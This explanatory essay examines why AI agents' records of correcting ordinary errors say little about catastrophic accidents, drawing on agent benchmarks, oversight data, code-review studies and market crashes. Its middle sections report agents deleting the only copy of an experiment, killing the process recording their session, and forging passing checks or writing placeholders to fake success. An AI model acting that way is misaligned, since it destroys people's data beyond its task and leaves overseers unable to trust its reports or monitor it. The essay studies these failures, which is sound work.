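# Why a good record of correcting AI errors may not protect against catastrophic ones

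## The argument in outline

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems make mistakes every day, and most seem to do little harm. A user spots the wrong answer, a software test rejects the faulty code, or an engineer restores the lost file from a backup. According to the argument, this record reassures many people much more than it should about the worst accidents, because the errors that people and machines manage to correct differ from the errors that could end in catastrophe. A long run of successes with correctable errors would then be weak evidence about the errors that nobody corrects in time. The argument covers only accidents, meaning harm that neither the AI system nor its user intended.

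The question matters because organisations use such records to decide what to entrust to AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that a system usually has to perform reliably in less critical settings before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. This is fairly safe if success in correcting small errors carries over to large ones. Otherwise, organisations give AI systems new powers based on a record from settings where the dangerous errors could not happen.

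### What counts as an AI mistake

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at the AI company Google DeepMind define a mistake in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of mental work.) They call a harmful output a mistake if the AI system did not know that the output would lead to harmful consequences that the developer did not intend, and if the user neither asked for the harm nor intended it. Their example is the AI system that suggested adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick, because it had mistaken a sarcastic remark for serious advice.

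Shah and colleagues contrast mistakes with two kinds of harm that involve an adversary. In misuse, the user deliberately gets the AI system to cause harm, as when a hacker uses one to attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, for example by giving confident answers that it "knows" to be wrong. Mistakes have no adversary and happen because the world is complicated. An AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as producing text) running a power grid might not be aware that a transmission line needs maintenance, overload the line, and cause an outage. The paper also distinguishes mistakes from structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems over a long enough period that there is, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them. Mistakes come from a short sequence of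 outputs, so that much time may not be available.

The word "know" has a technical meaning here. An AI system knows about a cause of harm if that cause lies within the system or its training, where the system could in principle have predicted it, whether or not it can put the cause into words. If a system jokes about death to a user at a funeral because nobody told it about the funeral, that is a mistake. A lending program that rejects applicants because part of the model marks them down for belonging to a minority is misaligned, though few people would think it was plotting. In everyday speech, people would call both of these errors.

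Real cases can be hard to classify. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file has made a mistake if nothing available to it marked the file as the only copy. It is much less clear that this was a mistake if the agent's instructions included a warning and it went ahead anyway. Shah and colleagues accept that their categories overlap and expect many concrete scenarios to be mixtures of them.

Engineers who test agents define errors differently, which matters when measuring correction. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) labels a step in an agent's work an error when the agent commits to a decision that changes something, the decision is wrong on the evidence available at that moment, and it sends the task away from any path that could still solve it. The step doesn't have to cause harm. The funeral joke would not be an error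 by this definition, since it was a good joke on the evidence available. It is therefore best to use "error" broadly, for any output or action that goes wrong, whether or not it is harmful or foreseeable, and "AI mistake" for the harmful kind that Shah and colleagues describe.

### Noticing, stopping and undoing

Error correction means noticing an error, stopping its effects and undoing them. The AI system, the software around it or people may do this, and they often share the work.

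Errors are easier to notice when one knows where to look. People have long practice at guessing where other people will go wrong, since human errors tend to come at the edges of what somebody knows, but AI systems err in other places. According to *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, a post on the computer-security blog Schneier on Security, what sets AI mistakes apart is "their weirdness", not their frequency or severity. A reviewer who checks only the difficult parts of an AI system's work, as would be sensible with a junior colleague, may miss an error in an easy line. Some failures also leave no sign in the final state. Rahman and colleagues call a failure silent when an agent's last step is correct but the agent has not solved its task.

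Someone or something must then be able to stop the damage. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay borrows two old devices from safety engineering to do this: circuit breakers, which stop an operation automatically at a set threshold, and fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state by default. In the power-grid example, an operator who sees the line overheating still has to cut the load before the line burns out.

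It is hard to define what counts as undoing an error. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, uses a strict test, under which a restored state matches its target if the same later actions lead to the same outcomes. A folder restored with the right files but the wrong access permissions may look correct, but it fails this test because a program that later tries to write to it can be blocked. Rahman and colleagues use a looser standard, under which an agent has recovered from its first mistake if it eventually solves the task. By that standard, an agent that makes a mistake, wipes somebody's data and still finishes the task has recovered. This is not error correction in the full sense, because the data are still gone.

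Correction needs all three steps to work, so their chances multiply. If noticing, stopping and undoing an error each worked 95 times in 100, given that the step before had worked, the whole sequence would work about 86 times in 100 (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857). If any step has no chance of working, the whole sequence fails, so even a perfect backup can't correct an error that no one notices.

The average correction rate is the share of all errors that are corrected before they cause lasting harm. Each error counts once, so a misspelt street name weighs as much as a wrong drug dose. This makes the rate easy to calculate, but it is also the source of the problem. The tail consists of the rarest and most harmful outcomes.

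In this argument, a catastrophe is harm so large and lasting that nothing done afterwards can repair it. In their textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) instead call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows for eventual recovery, and existential when humanity could never regain its full potential. The argument about correction depends on whether anyone can repair the harm, so it is not quite about disasters from which the world recovers, however terrible.

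People on both sides of the debate have described possible accidents on that scale. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, allow that misbehaviour by an agent in control of almost every consumer device might lead to "catastrophically widespread data loss". Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that designs a new compound on request, with destructive properties that the system had not identified. Most documented AI mistakes, such as a lost directory or a corrupted system, are far smaller. They matter to the argument because they show how correction fails in cases small enough that somebody can still find out what happened.

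### The numbered argument

With those terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Correction succeeds for most AI errors.
2. An error becomes a catastrophe only if correction fails.
3. Correction fails most often for errors that are fast, hidden or irreversible.
4. So catastrophes come disproportionately from fast, hidden or irreversible errors.
5. So the average correction rate is weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

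The opening claim, that correction mostly works, is a concession. If it were false, the reassuring record would disappear, but the later reasoning about catastrophes would be unaffected.

Almost by definition, catastrophes come only from uncorrected errors. If people notice an error, stop it and undo its effects, there was no catastrophe. But not every uncorrected error is a catastrophe. Many go uncorrected because they are trivial, like a typo in a document that nobody reads.

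The argument's factual support must therefore come mostly from premise 3. People can't correct hidden errors they haven't noticed. Fast errors do their harm before anybody can stop them, even if somebody is watching. After an irreversible action, no available step restores the earlier state. A bank can often return a mistaken payment, but no one can make a stranger forget a confidential email. Some of this is again true almost by definition, but how common such errors are, and how much worse correction works on them than on other errors, are empirical questions.

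Even if uncorrected errors are mostly fast, hidden or irreversible, it doesn't follow that catastrophes come mostly from those errors. They would also have to be about as capable of enormous harm as the other errors that go uncorrected. One can doubt this, since many errors stay hidden precisely because they change nothing that anyone cares about, whereas a city-wide blackout is hard to miss. A defender of the argument can answer that people notice the blackout because the harm has already happened, and that noticing only helps if it comes in time. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how much harm the typical hidden error could do.

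"Disproportionately" is also a modest word, meaning only that fast, hidden or irreversible errors account for a larger share of catastrophes than of all errors. A slow, visible and reversible error can still end in catastrophe if everyone who sees it leaves it for someone else to correct.

### How much follows

It is easy to slide between three versions of the conclusion, and they differ a great deal in strength.

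The weakest version of the argument is that the average correction rate doesn't fully measure safety. Suppose two AI systems have users who correct 99 of every 100 errors. The remaining error is usually a clumsy sentence with the first system and a wrong dose that the patient has already swallowed with the second. The second system is less safe, even though the correction rates are the same. Hardly anyone would dispute this version, which relies on little more than the fact that errors differ in severity.

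A stronger version of the argument is that the correction rate is nearly uninformative about catastrophe, and simple arithmetic gives this some support. Suppose one error in 10,000 could become a catastrophe. Whether people correct all of those dangerous errors or none of them, the overall correction rate changes by at most 0.01 of a percentage point, which is too little to notice in practice. The rate can still be indirect evidence, however, if the same safeguards handle both kinds of error. If one monitoring program reads every action and one team of engineers responds to every alarm, their success with ordinary errors is some reason to expect success with dangerous ones. The stronger version therefore needs an extra premise, that dangerous errors get past the safeguards in ways that ordinary errors don't, so the two correction rates can differ. The proposed examples are errors that are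 fast, hidden or irreversible.

The strongest version, that the risk of catastrophe is therefore high, does not follow from the premises. That risk depends on how many errors with catastrophic potential occur and how often they escape correction. Showing that a record is weak evidence does not establish either number, so the strongest version needs separate evidence about how often dangerous errors occur. Someone who has other grounds for thinking the risk low can accept every numbered step and still think so. Shah and colleagues hold roughly this position. They write that developers cannot wait to observe severe harms before deciding how to prevent them, but they still judge severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, largely because ordinary safety engineering already guards against human mistakes.

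People who disagree over AI accidents fall into two broad camps. The first, which includes Narayanan and Kapoor, expects monitoring, fail-safes and reversible designs to contain accidents. It favours resilience, the capacity to deal with harm when it comes, over what Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter AI as Normal Technology calls "trying to prevent all harm". The second, which includes Grey and Segerie, puts prevention first, arguing that humanity cannot learn from a disaster it never recovers from.

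## How often AI agents' mistakes are caught and undone

Nobody has measured the average correction rate for AI systems in general. That would require a complete list of errors, including those nobody noticed, and checking whether anyone undid each one. Laboratory studies and deployment data can serve as substitutes. In laboratory studies, people read all of an agent's work and can mark errors the agent missed. Deployment data cover far more activity but contain only the errors somebody noticed, and some datasets count actions but not errors.

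Premise 1, that most AI errors are corrected, looks doubtful in the laboratory studies but plausible in the deployment data. Much of the difference comes from who was available to correct the errors.

### Agents working alone

The largest laboratory count comes from Rahman and colleagues' study of hidden failures, which also produced TRAVERSE, a public benchmark that tests whether AI systems can find where an agent went wrong. They collected 2,518 runs, each one agent's whole attempt at one task. In 1,851 runs the agent worked in a command line (the study's "computer use" category), in 565 it repaired faults in real software projects, and in 102 it analysed biological data. Most of the agents ran on models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so newer ones may do better.

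Two people separately read each run and marked the first step that fitted the study's definition of an error. A third person settled disagreements, and the team dropped the few runs that stayed in dispute. The readers agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained an error and 0.73 on which step it was. On this scale, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

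About 1,120 runs contained a first mistake, and the agent still solved the task in 30.5% of them, well under half. That rate depends on what is counted. Another 588 runs failed although the readers could find no single step to blame. If each of those counts as an uncorrected error, agents recovered in 343 of roughly 1,710 runs, or 20%. The definition of a mistake also excludes slips that never threatened the task, such as a clumsy variable name. Agents make many of these, and including them would give a much higher rate.

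Rahman and colleagues had AI judges read the reasoning that each agent wrote after its first mistake and look for any acknowledgement that something had gone wrong. Agents acknowledged a problem in 61.5% of runs, about twice the share that they rescued, so many agents knew that something was wrong and still could not fix it. Most acknowledgements came only after the computer returned an error message. When nothing had visibly broken, agents caught their mistake in about one run in seven. These figures depend on AI judges reading whatever reasoning the agents wrote down, and the researchers call their findings on recovery and noticing "directional" because they come from smaller samples than the other results.

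An error that nobody fixes also tends to lead to more errors. In computer use, 5.3% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 58.1% of those that followed a wrong step. In software repair, the figures were 3.0% and 40.4%. If each step depended only on the one before it, a wrong step would begin a streak averaging about 2.4 wrong steps in computer use (1 ÷ (1 − 0.581)) and about 1.7 in software repair. Those streaks are short compared with the runs, which average around 30 steps. An agent often returns to sensible steps while the damage from the wrong ones remains, which would explain why more than four in five of the failed runs ended on a step that looked correct. Checking only the end of such a run would miss the error.

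### Why software agents recover more often

After a first mistake, agents solved the task 30.5% of the time overall, but software-repair agents did so 72% of the time and computer-use agents 19% of the time. The overall figure is much closer to 19% because nearly three-quarters of all the runs were computer use. If more of the runs had been software repair, the same agents would have had a reassuring average.

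The software agents corrected more of their errors, even though their written reasoning overlooked the mistake in 76% of cases and computer-use agents usually noticed theirs. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap to feedback from the environment. A software agent edits some code and runs the project's tests. If a test fails, the report often points to the line where the program broke. The agent changes that line and runs the tests again, and a pass confirms the repair. It can do all this without tracing the failure back to its own earlier decision. A computer-use agent may see that a command has failed, but often nothing in its environment identifies the earlier choice that caused the failure or confirms that a repair has worked.

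This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it by giving the same agents the same tasks with and without the tests. The two groups of runs differed in their tasks as well as their feedback, and mistakes in the command-line tasks may be harder to recover from. Rahman and colleagues did find the same pattern of failure under four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), so the harness is less likely to explain the gap.

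This kind of feedback also covers only what somebody thought to test. A web shop's test suite may confirm that the checkout page works but not detect that the agent deleted customer records while repairing the page.

### Harm in runs that passed

Rahman and colleagues looked for that sort of damage in a separate safety audit of every run, including those where the agent solved its task. A keyword scan flagged suspicious actions. An AI judge then read the whole run to decide whether each action was necessary and reversible, and whether the agent had acknowledged the risk. The audit found 65 unsafe actions, about one for every 39 runs, and none was necessary for the task. The agent acknowledged no risk in 97% of cases, and 75% of the actions were irreversible.

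In one run, an agent building a software project ran out of disk space, deleted the largest directory it could find to make room, and went on to pass the task. The directory held the only copy of a long experiment, so the deletion destroyed weeks of computation. Another agent deleted the packages installed in its own environment. A third killed the process that was recording its session, and its run still counted as solved.

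The judges disagreed more about this audit than about anything else in the study. Individual judges found an irreversible, destructive action in between 3 and 14 of the solved runs. The total of 65 may be too low, because the audit began with a keyword scan, and a simple pattern search misses 77% of these actions. The 75% may be too high for harmful actions in general. A judge is more likely to call a deletion unsafe if nobody can reverse it, so irreversibility probably affected which actions were listed.

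Even so, the audit shows that agents can solve a task and still leave uncorrected harm behind. Rahman and colleagues also found agents that forged a passing check or wrote a placeholder instead of a solution. Faking success is closer to misalignment than to a mistake, but it also means that some runs counted as solved were not.

### Twelve models facing the same errors

Agents make different errors at different moments, which makes it hard to compare how well they recover. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) addressed this by starting many models from the same error. They first had ten open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) attempt 487 simulated tasks, such as changing a customer's phone plan or managing a user's apps. From 4,568 attempts, they selected 129 moments just after an agent had made a real error that changed stored data. They restored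 the records and history exactly as they were at each moment, then had a model continue from there. In a typical error, the agent switched on roaming for the wrong phone line and the system returned an ordinary success message.

The researchers tested twelve models with four levels of help. At the first level, the model got no help. At the second, it was told that an earlier action had been an error, and at the third, it was also told which action. At the fourth, it got a description of the error and guidance on repairing it, including a repair the researchers had already tested, if they knew of one. A complete recovery meant undoing the error, leaving protected data intact and finishing the task. Where the simulation included a user, the agent also had to tell the user about the error, meet the user's request, follow company policy and make no false claims.

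GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, did best. Of the 75 errors it faced, it completed recovery from 12 (16%) without help and 20 (27%) with repair guidance. The table shows how Dokme and colleagues' results changed with each level of help.

| Help given | GPT-6.1-sol: error corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: complete recovery | All 12 models: error corrected | All 12 models: complete recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
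| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Told that an error occurred | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Told which action was wrong | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Given repair guidance | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

Telling a model that it had made an error, or even which action was wrong, made almost no difference for most models, so noticing the error was not their main obstacle. The computer-use agents in the study by Rahman and colleagues likewise usually noticed their mistakes but stayed stuck. This may also be why software tests help so much, since a failing test narrows down the fault as well as revealing it, and can be run again to check the repair.

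Complete recovery is a demanding standard, so the columns on corrected errors are the fairer comparison for premise 1. Even there, the best model with the most help corrected fewer than half the errors. In 18 of the 168 guided runs where the model corrected the error, it later undid the correction.

Completing the task did not reliably mean that the agent had fixed its error. In AppWorld, the part of the benchmark that simulates personal apps, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the original error in place, including duplicate payments in some runs. Rahman and colleagues counted a solved task as a recovery, so the share of runs in which the agent undid its first mistake could be lower than the 30.5% recovery rate.

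Other features of the selection make agents look worse than they would in everyday work. The 129 errors all changed stored data and left something to repair. The set excludes rejected commands and other failures that change nothing, after which an agent can usually just try again. In most runs the model also inherited another model's work, which is arguably harder to correct than its own. Dokme and colleagues caution that their set does not show how often agents make errors.

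Some errors were also impossible for any agent to fix. Before testing the models, Dokme and colleagues tried to establish whether each error could be repaired. They carried out a working repair for 57 errors, proved from the simulation's code that 15 could not be repaired, and could show neither for the remaining 57. Among the errors with a known repair, GPT-6.1-sol completed 54% of recoveries when it had guidance. For 12 of the 57 repairable errors, no model completed a repair at any level of help.

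The researchers also asked when repair became impossible. In 30 runs from one of the simulations, they checked after each action whether a working repair still existed. To identify the exact action that made repair impossible, they had to demonstrate a repair just before it and prove that none existed just after. They managed this nine times, and in every case the action was the error itself. An alarm one second after these errors would have been too late, so only prevention could have helped. Fourteen other errors were still repairable when the run ended, so there was plenty of time to correct them.

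Thirty runs from one simulation are a small basis for a general rule, and the proof method works only where the code determines the answer. Outside a simulation, many errors become gradually harder to undo, as other people act on a wrong record or a backup expires. Still, the result shows that errors may not stay correctable for long.

### Agents with people and software around them

Both laboratory studies leave out the people who normally oversee an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, examined how much oversight agents have in real use. It analyzed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a program or sending a message) from businesses and developers who build Claude into their own products. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such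 as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73%, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Claude made these classifications by reading each call together with the instructions and conversation around it. The researchers could not inspect the data by hand for privacy reasons, but they validated the method on internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it found that no human was involved, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats the figures on human involvement as upper bounds. Claude could also miss some human involvement, because a customer's staff may check the work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

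These figures count actions, most of which were presumably fine, and measure whether somebody was in a position to step in, not whether anybody did, so they are not correction rates. They also count long jobs more heavily than short ones, because a coding agent that edits a file 200 times contributes 200 calls. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the sample, and the laboratory results suggest that correction works best in that field.

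The 0.8% is consistent with the finding that 75% of unsafe actions were irreversible, because irreversible actions can be rare among all actions but common among harmful ones. The 0.8% would still come to about 8,000 actions in this sample. It may also be too low, since whether an action is reversible can depend on facts outside the conversation. Judging by its instructions, the agent that deleted the experiment was clearing disk space, and a command to delete a directory doesn't show whether a copy exists elsewhere.

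Humans had some involvement in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% of those on highly complex ones. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in when needed. That interpretation is reasonable, and about a third of the interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. But stepping in works only for errors that a person watching can see in time.

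### What code records show about correction

Software companies record what happens to each code change, so researchers can look more closely at how people correct mistakes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one mid-sized company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can inspect before anyone merges them. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI authorship.

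Over the period, the share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which cancel an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, a developer was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It appears to support premise 1, because people can easily undo a bad change to code and did not need to do so more often than before.

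It is less clear what the merge rate measures. A change may go unmerged because a reviewer caught an error or because its author abandoned the idea, and a change may be merged because it is good or because nobody looked at it closely. According to He and colleagues, the rate is a poor measure of quality once review has become lenient or automated. That happened at this company. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, the share with a comment written by a person fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

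The revert rate also leaves out errors that nobody noticed. A steady rate could mean that the AI-written code was about as good as the code before it, or that it was worse and people, looking at less of it, found a smaller share of the faults. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and the cost of maintaining the code later. Reverting a change restores the old code but not the data that the faulty code changed while it was running.

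The average correction rate depends heavily on how many errors go unnoticed. It equals *n* × *c*, where *n* is the share of errors that somebody notices in time and *c* is the share of noticed errors that are then stopped and undone. Company records can at best show *c*. Suppose a company corrects 95% of the errors it notices. If it notices 80% of all its errors, the true rate is 76%, and premise 1 holds. If it notices half of them, the rate is 47.5% and the premise fails, although the company's records look the same in both cases. With *c* at 95%, the premise holds only if *n* is above about 53%.

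Automated reviewers might raise *n*, but the evidence on how well AI systems find errors is mixed. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to read completed runs and name the first mistake. The best of them identified the exact step in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed computer-use runs. Deciding whether a run had failed was easier, though the models erred in opposite directions. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failed software runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had not failed. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 32% of the failed software runs. Reviewing a single code change is a smaller job than reading a whole run, so automated reviewers may do better at it.

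Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to find mistakes, and it did so better than much larger models. When Scout chose the best of several attempts at each task, success on one set of command-line tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. However, this method discards the bad attempts, so it works only where attempts have no outside effects, which rules out actions such as bank transfers.

People check AI-written code unevenly in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with an AI tool in these projects were closed without explicit review. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), by contrast, the typical project merged almost nothing without review. The results may differ partly because *3100 Opinions* calculates a rate for each project first, so that a few huge projects cannot dominate. Its sample may also differ.

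The same study found that, in projects that do skip reviews, 69% of agents' changes to tests went in without review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. This looks like sensible triage and supports the view that people concentrate on the errors that matter. But people choose what to review by how risky a change looks, and a fault in a test can let many later faults through.

### Where premise 1 holds

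Premise 1 is most credible for software work in which automatic tests identify errors, stored copies of the old code make changes easy to undo, and people still review a good share of the changes. Agents repairing software without human help recovered in 72% of the runs in which they made errors, and reviewers and users can catch more. Premise 1 is probably right for ordinary coding errors, but this is a judgement from several partial measurements, because no one has counted the unnoticed errors.

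On the evidence so far, AI agents working alone with little feedback do not have a good record of correcting their mistakes. Computer-use agents rescued 19% of the runs in which they made a mistake, and the best model that Dokme and colleagues tested corrected 21% of its errors unaided. Those errors were worse than average because the researchers selected ones that left damage behind. Counting every error would give a higher correction rate, but mainly by adding errors that needed no correction.

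Much of the work that organisations are starting to give to agents, in customer service, finance, medicine and administration, falls between these cases. People often oversee this work, but it seldom has anything like a test suite, and nobody has published figures on how often errors in it are caught. People who doubt premise 1 and people who accept it are both extrapolating when they talk about these fields.

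Even where AI agents' mistakes are usually caught and undone, this is largely because of tests, stored copies and reviewers, so the record is a weak basis for decisions. After a year of corrected errors, a company may conclude that its agent is reliable and cut back on human review. It would then be relying on a correction rate that the reviewers it removed had helped to produce. At the company studied by He and colleagues, human review had already lost nearly a quarter of its coverage.

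## Errors that are fast, hidden or irreversible

According to Premise 3, correction fails most often for errors that are fast, hidden or irreversible. The first two properties make it less likely that a correction will come before the harm. A fast error causes harm soon, and a hidden error delays correction because nobody has noticed the problem. An error is irreversible if the earlier state cannot be restored after the harm has happened.

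### The race between harm and correction

The simplest model of this race gives each side a constant rate. Suppose an error causes harm at a rate of *b* per hour, and people or machines correct it at a rate of *r* per hour. Without any correction, harm would take 1/*b* hours to arrive on average. Without any harm, correction would take 1/*r* hours. The chance that neither has happened after *t* hours is e^(−(*b* + *r*)*t*). Harm wins at time *t* if neither has happened by then and harm strikes at that moment, which has a probability density of *b* × e^(−(*b* + *r*)*t*). Summing this over all times gives a short formula:

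Probability that harm comes first = *b* ÷ (*b* + *r*)

The same probability equals the average time to correct divided by the sum of the two average times. The table applies this formula to three hypothetical errors.

| Error | Average time to harm | Average time to correct | Chance that harm comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 hours | 1 hour | about 1% (1 ÷ 101) |
| Fast | 1 minute | 1 hour | about 98% (60 ÷ 61) |
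| Hidden | 100 hours | 1,000 hours | about 91% (1,000 ÷ 1,100) |

The first two rows could come from the same team working equally well in both cases. That team would correct 99 in 100 ordinary errors in time, but about 2 in 100 fast ones.

The risk depends only on the ratio between the time an error takes to do harm and the time it takes to stop it, so "fast" and "hidden" are relative terms. An error that does its harm in a minute is fairly safe if an automatic cut-off reacts within a second on average, because the harm then happens before the cut-off less than 2% of the time. An error that takes a year to do harm is dangerous if people check for it once a decade.

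Correction also happens in stages, and its speed depends mostly on the slowest one. Suppose that, on average, people take 1,000 hours to notice an error and one more hour to stop it, while harm takes 100 hours. Harm then comes first about 91% of the time. Cutting the response from an hour to a second barely changes that figure, but cutting the time to notice the error to 10 hours lowers it to about 10%. For hidden errors, then, a faster emergency team helps very little until people can notice the errors sooner.

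The assumption of constant rates is a simplification, because some harms have a deadline, as when a company deletes its old backups after a fixed number of days. If harm always takes exactly 100 hours and correction takes an hour on average, the error is almost always corrected before it does harm, so the formula's 1% is too high. For the hidden error, the same change only lowers the figure from 91% to 90%. The assumption therefore affects the result less for badly hidden errors than for ordinary ones.

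Speed also matters in a second way, which the formula leaves out. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) points out that a model with the same error rate as a person makes more errors in a given time if it works faster. If an agent makes 20 errors a day and its reviewer can deal with 10, the backlog grows by 10 every day. None of those errors is fast on its own, but each new one waits longer for review than the last, so *r* falls. Even a slow error that would be easy to see can stay hidden because the reviewer has not reached it yet.

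Bianchi and colleagues build on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that serious accidents are nearly unavoidable in systems that are both complex and "tightly coupled", meaning that trouble in one part passes straight to the next. For a car that takes spoken instructions through a language model, they suggest a screen that asks the user to confirm each operation, so that the user can catch an error before the car acts on it. Their essay is conceptual and contains no measurements, and a confirmation screen helps only if the user reads it. The Anthropic data showed that experienced users of Claude Code often stop approving each step.

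If harm happens before people correct an error, the outcome depends on whether the harm can be undone. A good backup may limit the loss to a few hours, but without one the loss may be final. Let *u* be the share of cases in which harm can't be undone. The chance of lasting harm is *u* × *b* ÷ (*b* + *r*). The hidden error in the table has a 0.9% chance of causing lasting harm if *u* is 1%, and the ordinary error has a 1% chance if *u* is 100%. An error that people usually catch in time, but whose harm is permanent, can therefore be about as dangerous as a well hidden error whose harm people can nearly always repair.

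Sometimes the action is itself the harm, so the time to harm is zero and any correction comes too late to prevent it. This was true of all nine errors for which Dokme and colleagues could pinpoint when repair became impossible.

### Repeated errors in a long task

An agent working on a long task can enter this race many times. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) describes this with a three-state model. At each step the run is clean, contaminated (it contains an uncorrected error) or irreversibly failed. The table gives the chance of moving from each state to each of the others in one step.

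| State now | Clean next | Contaminated next | Irreversibly failed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − *q* | *q* | 0 |
| Contaminated | *r* | 1 − *r* − *b* | *b* |
| Irreversibly failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Here *q* is the chance of a new error, *r* the chance of recovering from one and *b* the chance that an existing error becomes a permanent failure. Once a run is contaminated, the chance that it fails before it recovers is again *b* ÷ (*b* + *r*). A fast error has a large *b*, and a hidden one has a small *r*. The bottom row of the table represents irreversibility, because a run in that state cannot leave it.

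Wang and colleagues give an example in which an agent has a 0.03 chance of making an error at each step (*q*), and an uncorrected error has a 0.05 chance of becoming permanent at each step (*b*). If agents never recover (*r* = 0), about one run in ten avoids failure for 100 steps, and only about half of those end clean, with no uncorrected error. If agents have a 0.25 chance of recovering at each step, about six runs in ten avoid failure, and nearly all of those end clean. A rough calculation also gives about six in ten. A run of 100 steps has about three errors, each with a 1 in 6 chance of becoming permanent (0.05 ÷ 0.30), and (5/6)³ ≈ 0.58.

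These values are illustrative. The model treats every failure as final, though people repair a great deal of real harm after it happens. A more realistic version would add a fourth state, harmed but repairable, with its own rate of recovery. The model also gives every error in the run the same *r* and *b*, but premise 3 is about how much errors differ.

The same study looked at 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. Claude read each run and recorded where the problem began. Errors typically entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom came after a further 67%. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or a checking tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but none of the responses fully removed the error. Agents typically changed their next action but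 kept the false belief that had caused the problem, so it came back in another form.

We cannot infer from these figures that *r* is zero, because the sample contains only failed runs and so excludes successful recoveries. The labels also come from an AI reader. The researchers report no check of its agreement with human readers, though in 59% of the runs that had human labels, its starting point was within one step of the human one.

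An error can be hidden even when the evidence against it is available, if nobody able to act notices the error in time. In 41 of the 95 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but the agent never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on.

Some errors are also much easier to overlook than others. In an experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, agents flagged an explicit error message from a tool in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. People can overlook AI errors for a related reason. A person who lacks the knowledge for a task will often say so, which prompts colleagues to check, but according to Schneier on Security a language model answers just as confidently when it is completely wrong.

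### Four hard cases

The definitions are easy to apply to invented errors but harder to apply to four real cases, two of which come from financial markets and do not involve modern AI.

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the flash crash. According to a joint report by the two US market regulators, a fund's automated program had begun selling about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures at a pace tied to trading volume, without regard to price. The Dow Jones index lost roughly 600 points in about five minutes and regained most of them in the next twenty minutes. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange had paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to rise when trading resumed. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their earlier level.

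This event was very fast, but so was the correction. The five-second pause took effect without a human committee, which could not have acted in time. A very fast error can still be corrected if somebody has already installed a safeguard that is about as fast and covers that kind of error. The reversal was incomplete, however, because the threshold was a 60% loss and a seller who lost 50% on a trade kept the loss.

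Knight Capital, a US trading firm, had no such safeguard on 1 August 2012. A technician had failed to update one of its eight servers, and when the market opened, old code on that server began sending large numbers of unintended orders. In about 45 minutes the firm made some 4 million trades and lost more than $460 million. According to a later order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, 97 automatic emails sent to staff before the market opened had pointed to the fault, but nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which made it worse.

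The race model fits Knight Capital imperfectly because the harm built up steadily instead of arriving all at once. The time taken to correct the error determined how much harm occurred, while the simple model covers only whether any occurred. The botched repair also shows that an attempt to raise *r* can raise *b*. AI agents have the same problem. In one benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, agents that retried an action after losing the confirmation repeated its outside effects in 53% of trials.

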